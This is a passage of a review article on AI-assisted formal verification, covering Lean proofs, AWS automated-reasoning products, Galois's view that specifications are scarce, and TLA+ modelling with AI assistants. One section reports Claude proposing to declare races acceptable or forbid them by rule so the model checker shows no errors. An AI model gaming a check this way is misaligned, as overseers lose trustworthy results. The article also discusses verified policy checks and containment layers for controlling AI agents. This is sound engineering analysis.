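One project with both times available had a gain of about that size. Ilya Sergey, whose group built Veil, used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker stops code from misusing references to data. According to Lean FRO, the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, roughly four times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about calls between functions took two days.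 Newer models have since replaced the versions of Claude he used, so the gain may be larger now.

Cook's best example from inside Amazon is a proof about Aurora, a database that AWS sells. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Cook and Shawn Bice, a vice president of AWS's AI services, write that one scientist used a language model with Lean to prove Aurora's segment repair protocol correct. They call the protocol Amazon's "most durability-critical distributed protocol", meaning that customers' data depends on it more than on any other. They say the proof took "a fraction of the time" it would have taken by hand.

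When Computer Weekly asked how large that fraction was, de Moura gave no figure. He said that testing every case of a complex protocol could take longer than the lifetime of the sun, which is true but compares proof with testing. He added that verifying such a protocol used to take perhaps ten times as much effort as writing it. The Aurora proof is still significant, because distributed protocols are much harder than de Moura's zlib example and one person verified a commercially important one. But it doesn't support a claim of a thousandfold gain. Cook and Bice also don't say whether the proof covers Aurora's running code or only the protocol's design.

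Cook nonetheless predicts that agentic coding tools and formal proof "will completely change how code is written", and says that this is already happening at Amazon. He was answering Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who asked in his *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (February 2026) what developers should watch in the coming year.

### Rules that agents cannot break

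Cook is most interested in using proof to control AI agents. He would have people decide in advance what agents must never do and let software check every action. Organisations control people with reviews, sign-offs and the threat of punishment, but he points out that agents do not fear jail. If a company instead held employees responsible for everything their agents do, someone with a thousand agents would spend all day reading their output and still miss things. Cook has also discussed agents and security with Kathleen Fisher, who led a military software-verification programme, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

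One of his examples of a rule is "credentials are never logged". Passwords and access keys should not end up in log files, where many employees can read them. AWS already enforces this on its own services with an analysis that tracks where data flows. For agents, the process would begin with people agreeing on the rule in ordinary language. A model would then translate it into temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

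```
always:  if a value is a credential, no step writes it to a log
```

Temporal logic can also state rules about order, such as that calls to two procedures must strictly alternate.

The translation may be wrong, so the software gets several and uses a theorem prover to check whether they mean the same thing. Suppose one translation forbids logging passwords, while another forbids logging passwords and temporary access tokens. The prover finds a case where the two give different results, a log entry containing a token, and the software prompts a person to choose the intended meaning. Even when the translations match, the software can pick out borderline cases and describe them in plain language for someone who cannot read logic.

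Next, the agent proposes an action, such as running a script that retries failed logins and saves each failed request, including the password, to a log file for debugging. Before the script runs, a checker traces the path from the password to the log file and blocks the script, so the agent has to try something else. If the rule turns out to be too strict or too loose, people can change it and replay the agents' past actions to see which ones the new version would have stopped.

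Amazon already sells a feature called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which lets customers describe in ordinary language which tools and data an agent may use and checks each request in milliseconds. A newer product, Greenlight, came out in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026), Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said Greenlight uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls and other critical outcomes.

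The rules Cook has in mind are harder to enforce than access controls, which a checker can evaluate one request at a time. He gives the example of a bank whose agents must not pass information between its consumer and investment arms. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's records and to send messages to the investment arm, but it breaks the rule if a message contains what it read. The checker therefore has to track information through a series of actions, possibly by several agents. If an action is a program with loops, the checker may also be unable to decide whether the rule holds, and to be safe it must then block the action.

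According to Computer Weekly, AWS used Lean to verify the policy language that limits what AgentCore's agents can do. Work on Cedar, AWS's language for access policies, shows what such a proof covers. Lean FRO's *Lean Powers Secure Software at AWS* describes a model of Cedar in Lean, about a tenth the size of the production code, with proofs about the model. AWS tests the production code, which is in Rust, by running millions of random inputs through both it and the model and comparing the results. This is good evidence that Cedar will apply a customer's policy as written, but the policy itself may still be wrong.

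Cook sometimes blurs this. He told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in an agent's policy authorises something its designers never intended, and that formal verification "eliminates this structural risk". It can do so only if somebody states the missing restriction. A solver can show people surprising things that a policy allows, but they have to notice that something is wrong. Cook also said that proof gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave. AWS is more careful on its security blog, where it says that automated reasoning does not achieve perfection because it assumes, for example, that compilers and processors have no bugs.

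### What "up to 99%" accuracy means

A related AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a mortgage lender that uploads its approval policy. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which staff can inspect and test. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the answer too, and an SMT solver compares it with the rules. The answer is valid if it follows from the rules, invalid if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on unstated facts. AWS charges by the amount of text checked.

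In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park. Low-season admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The simplest calculation supports that answer, giving a total of $35.75. But visitors may also pay part of the admission price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%, but with $15 of them the total falls to $35.34, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found both cases and did not approve the answer. Two Claude models that were used to judge the answer directly accepted it as correct.

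AWS's launch notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". It did not define accuracy, and the company was still using the figure in June 2026. The number that An and colleagues, who built the product, report at this level is what they call soundness:

```
soundness = 1 - (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)
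```

They ran 563 test answers through the system three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved 10, so soundness was 99.4%. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on soundness. The authors acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approves, which was 14.9%.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness |
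|---|---|---|---|
| AWS checks, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| AWS checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model verdicts that must agree, no solver | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |

The system got 42.4% of all its decisions right. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in eighteen. A reader told of "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would expect much better figures.

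The product may still be useful. An and colleagues designed it for businesses where approving a wrong answer does far more harm than holding back a right one, and it made a third as many wrong approvals as the language-model judges. An answer that fails the check can go to a person or back to the chatbot with an explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision by the chatbot raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%. The main test also used the translator's policies without human corrections. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human work raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none.

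The table also gives some evidence on Cook's method of comparing translations. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it nearly halved the correct answers that got through. The method cannot catch a mistake that all the models make, such as misreading an ambiguous pronoun in the same way. The loss of correct answers may be smaller for agents, because their commands are already in a formal language and only the rules need translating, whereas every chatbot answer must be translated from English.

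### What Cook thinks will stay hard

Cook does not expect better models to remove every obstacle. He named three to Vogels, and his essay explains them with examples.

The first is turning what people mean into logic. An employer might offer a benefit to anyone with a contract for at least 20% of a full-time job. An employee says, "I spend 20% of my time at work." That could describe the contract or how the employee spends the week, and whether the employee qualifies depends on which is meant. Comparing translations into logic can reveal the ambiguity, but only the employee can resolve it. AWS keeps adding features to help with translation. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one that changes a formal policy until it passes the customer's own tests. A policy can overfit its tests, however, as de Moura warns that AI-written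 code can.

People also have to agree on the rules, which Cook finds surprisingly difficult. Even within Amazon, it was hard to settle what an access policy means. Laws contradict themselves, and some rules change every year. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund when a flight is at least five hours late, but does not make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim. A model can point out the gap but has no authority to fill it, so this difficulty would remain however good the models became.

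The last is computation. Checking a statement against rules is, in Cook's words, "NP-complete if you're lucky", meaning no known method is fast in every case. Otherwise it is undecidable. In his essay, Cook imagines a tax rate that is 30% if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and 40% if not. That question has been open since 1742, so a checker could narrow the rate only to 30% or 40%. Real tax codes contain nothing like this, but proofs about large programs do run into problems that are too hard to finish. Cook says models already help by guiding the search for proofs, though he expects scale will always be a challenge.

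### Brooker's case for specifications without proofs

Marc Brooker, a distinguished engineer at AWS, agrees with Cook that people should state clearly what software must do, but he is less concerned with proving that the software does it. On Software Engineering Radio in March 2026, he said that teams at Amazon began by prompting an AI for one change at a time. The model would make the change but break something else because it no longer accounted for earlier requirements. Teams that kept a written specification and had the agents build from it had less of this trouble. By "specification" he means any description as precise as the job needs, which may be in ordinary English.

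Agents then write code from the specification and also extract properties from it for testing. For example, when a team built a driver that connects Java programs to a database called Aurora DSQL, one property was that every attempt to connect must contain an authorization token. A property-based test generates thousands or millions of different sequences of calls to the driver and checks the property each time, whereas a human tester might have written five or six cases. For the sorting function, such a test would generate random lists and check that each output was in order and contained the same items as the input.

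This is much stronger than ordinary testing, but it is not formal verification because it does not cover every case. Brooker still expects people to stop reading a lot of generated code, much as programmers stopped reading assembly code. Kleppmann makes the same comparison, but he relies on a proof to make it safe not to read the code, while Brooker would often settle for a good specification and thorough tests.

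His view reflects how AWS works. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a range of methods. Proof takes the most effort, so engineers use it where a mistake would be serious enough to justify it, such as at the boundary that keeps one customer's virtual machine from attacking the computer it shares with others. Elsewhere, they inject faults, feed programs random inputs, or run a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing of every message. Many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so AWS turned to P, an existing language in which they describe a system as communicating state machines. The team behind S3, Amazon's storage service, used P to check a risky redesign and removed several bugs before release.

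Engineers can model-check a formal specification before writing any code and later use the same specification to decide whether a test result is right. A tool called PObserve compares the logs of a running system with its P specification, which helps detect code that does not match the verified design. AWS also tests systems that it has proved correct. When it replaced the engine that authorises a billion requests a second, it proved the new engine correct and also compared it with quadrillions of real decisions.

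In terms of the earlier inequality, Brooker and Desai spread the cost of the specification, S, over many uses and often leave out the proof, P. Formal methods have also helped AWS make its software faster. By modelling Aurora's commit protocol, AWS found that it could safely save half a network round trip, and a proof let it adopt faster encryption code, which raised throughput by up to 94% on one type of processor. These gains are a reason to use formal methods even when bugs cost little.

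A cloud service may not recover from a brief overload, because programs that got no answer keep retrying and sustain the overload. Brooker and Desai say that this kind of failure does not fit neatly into the standard categories of specification, which are that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually happens. AWS engineers study it with simulations, which estimate how a system will behave but do not prove it.

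Outside critics doubt that developers who generate code casually will do any of this. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a fundamental disconnect between "vibe coding", in which people accept what a model writes with little scrutiny, and the rigour they would need for checking, unless the checking is fully automatic. Brooker thinks developers accept checking once they have to maintain what they built. But he and Desai report that many experienced engineers who join AWS have never used this kind of simulation testing, which requires no proofs. They expect language models, which already write unit tests, to help by writing formal models and specifications.

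## Galois: cheap proofs, scarce specifications

Brooker wants teams to write specifications even when they won't be used in a proof, and he accepts ordinary English if it is precise enough. A proof needs a formal specification, and Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, thinks nobody can write one for most software. Like Kleppmann and de Moura, he expects proofs to become easy to produce, but he thinks verification will then stall because so few systems have a formal specification to be verified against.

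Dodds already held both parts of this view in December 2024, when his talk slides, *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds 2024), listed proofs as "close" and specifications as "far". Like Kleppmann, he was optimistic about proofs because the checker can catch a bad guess. People used to do much of the guessing, which Dodds calls "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students", and a language model can do it instead. Developers can also use the checker's results to train better models.

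Dodds thought cheap proofs would let engineers translate tens of millions of lines of C with a guarantee of memory safety, or add proofs to an operating system as large as Linux. He thought such projects were already possible but far too expensive. He still had little evidence that the cost would fall, and some of it came from a Google DeepMind system's results on olympiad mathematics. Nine months later, he had run his own test.

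### Formalizing an old paper with Claude Code

Dodds taught himself Lean in 2025 and found it more frustrating than any other kind of tool he had used. He tried some models that researchers had trained specially to prove Lean theorems, but none of them really helped. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from September 2025, he explains why by dividing the work into five tasks:

1. working out which concepts and theorems a theory needs
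2. expressing them in Lean's syntax, types and libraries
3. breaking large theorems into smaller lemmas
4. proving each theorem or lemma
5. finding out why Lean rejected something

The specialised models helped only with proving, but in practice the tasks affect one another. Dodds gives the example of trying to prove that an operation is associative, meaning that (a · b) · c always equals a · (b · c). The proof fails, and he discovers that the type he chose for the data makes the statement false. Breaking down other theorems differently might avoid the problem, but in this case he has to switch to a finite map, a table with finitely many entries, then rewrite several definitions and proofs and check that the mathematics still holds. This sort of trouble bothered him more than proving any single theorem. It looked to him like software engineering, so he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding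 agent, which can edit files, run Lean and read its error messages.

Dodds chose *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2009 paper he wrote with three colleagues. It presents a logic for programs in which one thread can start others and later wait for them to finish. Each thread holds permissions that control what it may do, and the logic is used to prove that threads keep to them. Dodds had last worked on it 15 years earlier and had forgotten almost all the details.

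Claude converted the paper to plain text and wrote a plan for formalizing it. Dodds acted as project manager, typically asking for the next stage of the plan. He had Claude state each theorem with a placeholder for the proof, then write the proof in a later step. He avoided writing Lean himself, except to fix a few errors, mostly in syntax. When he published his account, he was about halfway through the plan and had 2,535 lines of Lean, of which about 1,232 were proof. Claude had even made the switch to finite maps, although its first attempt went wrong and Dodds supervised the second closely.

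His experience of managing Claude varied a great deal:

| Outcome | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Miracles" | Rare | Claude got a large, complex task right at the first attempt |
| Slow progress | The typical case | The first attempt was roughly right but needed further rounds with Dodds |
| Thrashing | Fairly common | Claude kept trying similar fixes for the same error, often after a change to a basic type |
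| Shallow persistent mistakes | Fairly rare | Claude repeatedly failed to fix something simple, often a parsing error |
| Deep persistent mistakes | Rare | Claude misunderstood a concept, Dodds missed it, and Lean reported no error |

The deep mistakes did the most damage. Claude would write a mistake into the comments, then later read those comments and treat them as correct. By the time Dodds noticed, many other changes could depend on the mistake, and he needed all his experience with theorem provers to undo them. Because of these rare cases, he thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Each request also took five to ten minutes, and he could not easily do anything else while he waited.

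This was an impression, as he did not formalize the paper by hand for comparison. Dodds mentions a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If he shared their bias, the delay was longer than he thought.

Dodds was also not fully confident in the result. Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, but the definitions might not match the paper. Dodds says definitions make up more than 60% of the code, though by his own line counts everything except proofs is only about half. An expert would still have to audit those 1,300 lines.

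### Why he foresaw a "bitter lesson"

Dodds nevertheless concluded that a "bitter lesson" was coming for formal methods. The phrase comes from the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power keep overtaking methods that rely on experts' knowledge of a field. Dodds says this has already happened in image recognition and language translation. In his experiment, a coding agent not designed or marketed for theorem proving was more useful to him than models trained for the purpose, and it did what no tool could have done a year earlier.

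He therefore expects AI tools with no special knowledge of the field to make much of its careful, clever work obsolete. He thinks the field's ideas should last longer, because AI systems will also need ways to decompose, analyse and debug proofs. He saw some evidence of this halfway through the project, when Claude became noticeably better at proving theorems after he installed a tool that let it inspect the state of a proof and run small tests. This supports de Moura's argument that a proof platform should give detailed feedback.

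Models are now far stronger than the one Dodds used, and his judgement about speed no longer holds. Seven months after his experiment, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reported a 7,800-line correctness proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler. The proof took about 96 hours with Claude Code and Opus 4.6, whereas a comparable one by the same researcher had taken several months by hand. Experience from the earlier proof may have helped, but it could hardly account for the whole difference. By October 2026, Anthropic was using Claude for proofs about the compiled code of whole libraries, and this work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

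### Why a browser is harder than a compiler

Three months before he published the experiment, Dodds described the problem he expected to remain. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it hands over a formally verified version of GCC, a C compiler, within a year. The world's leaders give Xavier Leroy, who wrote CompCert, a huge budget, and he hires enough mathematicians to finish the proof. Dodds bets that this would cost less than one phase of Marvel's superhero films, which he puts at $2.2–2.4 billion. He calls verifying GCC "merely expensive" because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler.

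Dodds then imagines that the aliens want a verified web browser. Leroy has to ask them what a browser formally is, and nobody can tell him. More money would not help, because the mathematicians have no statement to prove. Dodds believes that outside a few domains, a precise and coherent specification is impossible to write. His examples include word processors and even PDF.

This difficulty is more serious than the one Kleppmann allows for. Kleppmann treats writing the specification as an amount of work, S, that AI can help reduce, but according to Dodds, nobody knows how to write one for a browser, however much effort they put in.

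He says the most useful formal specifications are often mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated, broadly agreed upon, and stable under change. The two-line specification of the sorting function has all five characteristics. It uses only comparison and counting, and a programmer can use it to work out what the function will return without reading the code. It is encapsulated because it describes only the list that goes in and the list that comes out. People agree on what sorting means. If a programmer replaces insertion sort with a faster method, neither line has to change.

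Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are more complicated than a sorting function, but Dodds considers them "naturally formalizable" too. He thinks it is no coincidence that they are also the best-known successes of formal verification. Outsiders who see seL4 and CompCert ask why nobody can verify the systems they work on. Dodds answers that the famous examples come from a tiny and very unrepresentative niche.

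Developers write informal specifications for other software, such as manuals, design documents and descriptions of what a user should be able to do. Dodds says slide decks are astoundingly common in US government projects. For an old system, the specification may be whatever the system does now, so any change violates it. De Moura's method of using a simple program as the specification for a fast one does not help much here. An engineer could prove that a new browser behaves exactly like the old one, but the old browser is neither simple nor known to be correct.

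The 2024 slides rank systems by how hard they are to specify. Cryptographic algorithms are easiest, followed by operating systems, document formats, physical systems such as nuclear reactors, web browsers, AI tools for chemical synthesis and, hardest, general conversational AI. Dodds knew of real examples in industry only for the two easiest kinds. He explains the difference by comparing a rule for an operating system with one for a chemistry tool.

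The operating system must not let data flow from a high security level to a low one. An engineer can label the data with levels, describe each operation in logic, and prove that every operation respects the labels. To prove that the chemistry tool never generates chemicals that harm humans, an engineer would first need a model of chemistry and human biology detailed enough to estimate the chance of harm. They would also have to decide what counts as harm, which depends partly on law and social convention, and consider chemicals that are dangerous only in combination.

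Dodds predicts, without giving a date, that once proofs take little effort, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Events so far fit the direction of his forecast, since much of the large-scale work of 2026 has been on cryptography and widely shared libraries. But nobody has verified GCC, let alone every compiler, so his prediction that people will get stuck remains untested.

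The forecast also depends on how much people want to prove. Nobody can state everything a browser should do, but memory safety is easy to state. Dodds cites it as a simple specification, and it applies to a word processor as well as to a compiler. Easier proofs could therefore remove many dangerous bugs from software that has no full specification. Dodds had included such limited guarantees among his hopes in 2024, so his forecast makes most sense as one about proving that a program does everything it should.

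### A specification for PDF

His argument that specifications don't exist rests on more than browsers, which are so large that the example alone would be easy to dismiss. PDF is a much smaller case, and Galois tried to formalize it as part of SafeDocs, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Galois wrote a formal definition of PDF in Daedalus, its own language for describing file formats. The team worked closely with the PDF Association and tested the definition on millions of cases.

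According to Dodds, Galois's definition was neither "descriptive" nor "normative". It was not descriptive because real parsers, the programs that read PDF files, behaved differently from it and from one another. A normative definition can be useful even when programs depart from it, because everyone accepts that the programs are then wrong. But a difference between a parser and Galois's definition did not show that the parser had a bug.

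Suppose a file slightly violates the formal definition, but two popular PDF readers open it anyway, one showing a blank line where the other shows text. Galois could prove that a third reader follows the definition exactly and rejects the file. The proof would be valid, but a customer who needs to open the file would call the verified reader broken. Its maker would then have good reason to change it to accept the file, and the theorem would no longer hold for the changed reader.

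Agreement is the most clearly missing of the five characteristics. Neither a better theorem prover nor a model that writes ten alternative definitions of PDF can supply it, because the makers of existing readers would still have to accept one of the definitions. Cook had a similar difficulty at Amazon when people had to settle what an access policy meant. But agreement is unusually hard for PDF because it is an old format with many independent readers. A company that designs a new format and writes the only program for reading it can decide what counts as a bug.

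PDF is also a problem for Dodds's list of naturally formalizable systems, which includes parsers. A parser for a tidy network protocol may belong there, but a PDF parser does not, so he could not tell from the kind of program alone whether a good specification was possible.

### What he thinks cheap proof leaves undone

By 2026, the assumption that proofs are easy to produce had become Dodds's starting point. In *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, a lecture at the University of Washington on 16 April, he suggested that people might soon verify generated code as fast as AI writes it (Dodds, 2026). He added that AI systems themselves may be the software that most needs verification.

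*Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a written summary of the lecture, lists three obstacles. One is the cost of proof, which Dodds called a key barrier in 2024 and the summary describes as "possibly solved". The other two are world modelling and specification. The summary calls specification "the end boss", a video game term for the last and strongest opponent.

For ordinary code, world modelling means describing everything the program depends on. To prove something in Lean about a C or Rust program, an engineer needs a Lean version of the program and formal descriptions of the programming language, the hardware, the operating system and the libraries. A mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless. Even a correct model may leave out something that matters. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks extract secrets by measuring how long processor operations take, so a proof based on a model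 without timing offers no protection against them. Dodds expects bugs to cluster just outside whatever part of the system engineers verify. In the week of the lecture, Claude had found a memory bug in Lean's own runtime, the code that Lean programs need in order to run.

If an AI system writes both the program and the specification, it sets the standard by which its own work is judged. But if people write or check the specification, they may not save much reading compared with reading the code. The specification of seL4 has about 5,000 lines, more than half as many as the kernel's C code, and someone who wants to know exactly what the proof guarantees has to understand them. Dodds considers seL4 one of the easiest systems to specify.

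A member of the audience pointed out that making proofs easier to produce could make specifications worse, because people often discover what is wrong with a specification while trying to prove it. If the proof is suspiciously easy, the specification is probably too weak, and if it is impossible, the specification may not match the code. For example, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification that its output is sorted. Someone proving this by hand would finish in one line and wonder why. If a model does the proof and the user sees only that it succeeded, the user doesn't get that warning.

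This is a good objection, but easy proofs could still help improve specifications. Before asking for a real sorting function, a programmer could ask a model for the shortest useless program that satisfies the specification, along with a proof that it does. If the program simply returned an empty list, the programmer would easily see which clause was missing. Such loopholes are harder to find in a specification of thousands of lines, but models can make many attempts. Dodds has also suggested that people and AI could write specifications together. *FVSpec* (2026) turns property-based tests from real software, which already record some of what programmers want, into Lean proof challenges.

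The lecture's most ambitious proposal was to contain an AI agent inside layers of verified software. A verified permission system would run in a verified container, a sealed environment for programs. The container would run on a verified Linux kernel, and the kernel on verified hardware. Dodds thinks the project may be infeasible. By his own argument, making proofs easy to produce would not be enough, because engineers would first need specifications for the containers and Linux, including the kernel's internal interfaces.

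Runtime Verification, another verification company, has since reached a similar view. *The proof is in the spec*, which Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote for the company in September, discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalize one of Anthropic's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of concurrent steps. Tolmach and Klaus considered this an excellent way to find bugs but said it did not show that the code was correct. In their experience, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

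Both companies sell these scarcer skills, so they have an interest in saying that the skills will remain valuable. But Dodds's case doesn't depend on trusting him, because others can easily check the disagreement among PDF readers. He is also frank about how limited the market is, admitting in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that most of his sales calls ended without a project that would help the client.

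## Distributed-systems engineers: AI-written models that find design bugs

Dodds argued that nobody can say what a web browser should do. Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, can usually state the properties they care about most. They may be unable to specify everything a database does, but they know it must never lose data it has reported as saved. It is harder for them to tell whether a design meets that requirement when computers crash and messages arrive late.

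A TLA+ model can help engineers find bugs in a design before anyone writes the code. A model checker tests the design automatically, so nobody has to write a proof. Several distributed-systems engineers therefore expect language models to spread design models sooner than proofs of code. Even a rough model is useful once it exposes a serious mistake, but a proof guarantees nothing until it is finished. In 2017, an engineer on Microsoft's Azure DNS service used TLA+ to design a system for coordinating snapshots. According to *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023), TLA+ caught a bug that the engineer had introduced while trying to optimise the design. The bug took 12 steps to appear, and ordinary testing would not have uncovered it.

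Murat Demirbas, a researcher at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026) that fixing a model is faster than tracking down rare cases in an implementation. He proposes that engineers design in TLA+ first, then give the checked model to an AI system that writes the code. The model's execution traces become tests of whether the code behaves the same way, and the model's invariants become property-based tests like those Brooker describes at Amazon, but these tests don't prove the code correct.

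### How a model exposes a race

A lock is supposed to stop two threads of a program from changing the same data at once. In a naive version, each thread looks to see whether the lock is free and, if so, takes it. A TLA+ model of this has variables, a starting state, and actions that say which steps are possible. In plain notation:

```
start:      lock = free, every thread is "idle"

Check(t):   possible if t is "idle" and lock = free
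            t becomes "ready"
Take(t):    possible if t is "ready"
            lock becomes taken, t becomes "inside"
Leave(t):   possible if t is "inside"
            lock becomes free, t becomes "idle"

invariant:  at most one thread is "inside"
```

A state is one set of values for all the variables. TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, begins at the starting state, tries every possible action, and does the same from each new state it reaches. It covers all states one step from the start before it moves on to those two steps away. With two threads, A and B, it finds a state that breaks the invariant after four steps and prints the path to it:

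| Step | Action | Lock | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | free | idle | idle |
| 1 | Check(A) | free | ready | idle |
| 2 | Check(B) | free | ready | ready |
| 3 | Take(A) | taken | inside | ready |
| 4 | Take(B) | taken | inside | inside |

Both threads checked the lock before either acquired it. In a running program, the time between checking and acquiring is so short that a test could run many times without producing this ordering.

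Processors have an instruction that checks and takes a lock in one indivisible step. To model it, an engineer merges Check and Take into a single action. TLC then finds only three reachable states (nobody inside, A inside, B inside), and all satisfy the invariant.

A model can also be misleading. If the real code checks a lock and takes it in two separate steps, but the engineer models them as one, TLC will report no problem even though the lock is broken. Much of the skill in modeling is deciding which steps to separate and what to leave out.

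"At most one thread is inside" is a safety property: it requires that something bad never happens. Engineers also want liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as every thread inside eventually leaving. The model above would fail this liveness property too, because nothing in it forces a thread to take its next step. The engineer has to add a fairness assumption, which is that a step that stays possible will eventually happen.

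### A race in Azure Storage

Cheng Huang, who works on Microsoft's Azure Storage, had written TLA+ by hand for about a decade before he asked an AI assistant to derive a model from production code. Huang reports in *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling* (2025) that this uncovered a bug that could have caused data loss. The bug had escaped thorough design and code reviews and extensive testing.

The service relies on Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on decisions even if some of them fail. One computer acts as leader, and another can take over. In simplified form, the race goes like this:

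1. The old leader finds that nothing refers to a piece of data and sends an instruction to delete it.
2. Another computer becomes leader.
3. The new leader adds a reference to the same data.
4. The old leader's deletion takes effect, and the reference now points to nothing.

Each leader's action makes sense on its own. The mistake appears only when the two overlap, as with the threads and the lock.

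Huang gave the assistant, GitHub Copilot, little more than a feature's name and its code directory. It found the relevant files, described how they worked, and wrote a first model with more than ten invariants. The main safety invariant was the one he expected, but he noticed that the model lacked a mechanism the code uses to detect conflicting updates, and he had to ask for it. TLC then reported a violation, and a search of the code's history revealed a lock that the model also lacked. The AI found the Paxos race within hours, but an expert was guiding it. Someone who didn't know the code could have mistaken a gap in the model for a bug in the service.

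Huang also reports that Helen, a colleague at Azure Storage, wrote her first production model in five hours with Copilot and ChatGPT. Her only preparation was a set of training videos by Leslie Lamport, the inventor of TLA+. Huang's own first model had taken him a month. He presents this under the heading "Cost of Formal Methods Trending Zero".

The comparison involves two people and two different models, so it can't establish how much time AI saves. It also covers only the effort of getting started, not the upkeep a model needs as the code changes. Huang describes future software with an analogy from Doug Burger of Microsoft Research, who compares it to a peach, with AI-generated code as the soft outside and a hard core that formal methods guarantee to be correct. A TLA+ model alone doesn't provide that guarantee, because the code may not match the model.

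Huang has since packaged his method so that others can use it on their own code. His *Lamport Agent* (2025) demonstrates it on 3FS, an open-source file system from the AI company DeepSeek. 3FS keeps copies of data on a chain of servers. A write enters at one end and becomes final when it reaches the other. A server in the middle can answer a read itself unless it holds a write that isn't final yet. Then it must check with the last server which version is current. Every read must return the latest final write, even while servers fail and rejoin.

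The agent made a six-phase plan. It documented normal operation, then failure handling, then wrote seven safety invariants and one liveness invariant before starting on the TLA+. Huang points out that a user could stop at the invariants and still understand the code better. He also found that the agent fixed its own errors and argued with him much as a colleague would.

### Newcomers with an AI assistant

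Demirbas has seen a larger group of beginners learn TLA+ with and without AI. MongoDB's first TLA+ workshop lasted two days, including a day and a half of instruction. People liked the material, but only one or two went on to write models. The second workshop, on 11 May 2026, had less than two hours of instruction. Participants then worked with Claude Code and asked the teachers for help when they got stuck. Almost all of them started a model, and almost all of those who did modelled part of a project they were working on. Demirbas estimates a tenfold improvement.

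The teachers no longer needed to cover syntax in detail. They taught participants enough to read a model and understand what they were asking TLC to check. In a survey afterwards, participants said modelling had revealed liveness problems and ambiguities in their designs. One participant had tried TLA+ before language models existed and found it "prohibitively difficult".

*Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* gives no attendance figures, and the first workshop differed in more than its lack of AI. Experts also sat down with anyone who hesitated. Starting a model in a workshop is easier than keeping one up to date for years, and participants most often suggested finding ways to make TLA+ a habit. Demirbas now sees a path to his own modest target of "100 true fans".

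In June 2025, after reading Huang's first account, Hillel Wayne tested how much Claude 3.7 could help beginners. He described the results in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), an issue of his newsletter, Computer Things. Claude was good at the chores that put people off. It fixed syntax errors for which TLA+'s 30-year-old parser gives poor messages, accurately summarised error traces of more than 20 steps, and added the tedious clauses that list which variables each action leaves unchanged. If Wayne described a property precisely in English, Claude could usually translate it into TLA+.

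Claude was worse at deciding what a model should specify. When TLC found a race, Claude sometimes proposed declaring races acceptable or adding a rule that they never happen. For the naive lock, that would mean allowing two threads inside, or forbidding both from being ready at once. TLC would then report no errors, but the lock would still be broken. The proper fix is to model a mechanism that prevents the race, such as the indivisible instruction. Claude also struggled to think of useful properties, and most of its suggestions were trivial or tied too closely to details of the code.

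Huang's assistant had found the right safety invariant by itself. One likely reason for the difference is that it could read the whole production system, while Wayne gave Claude only prompts and an occasional Python script. Wayne suspected that this lack of context caused some of the bad repairs. He still concluded that AI was an immense help, and worried that it would make his work as a TLA+ consultant obsolete.

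### What the benchmarks measured

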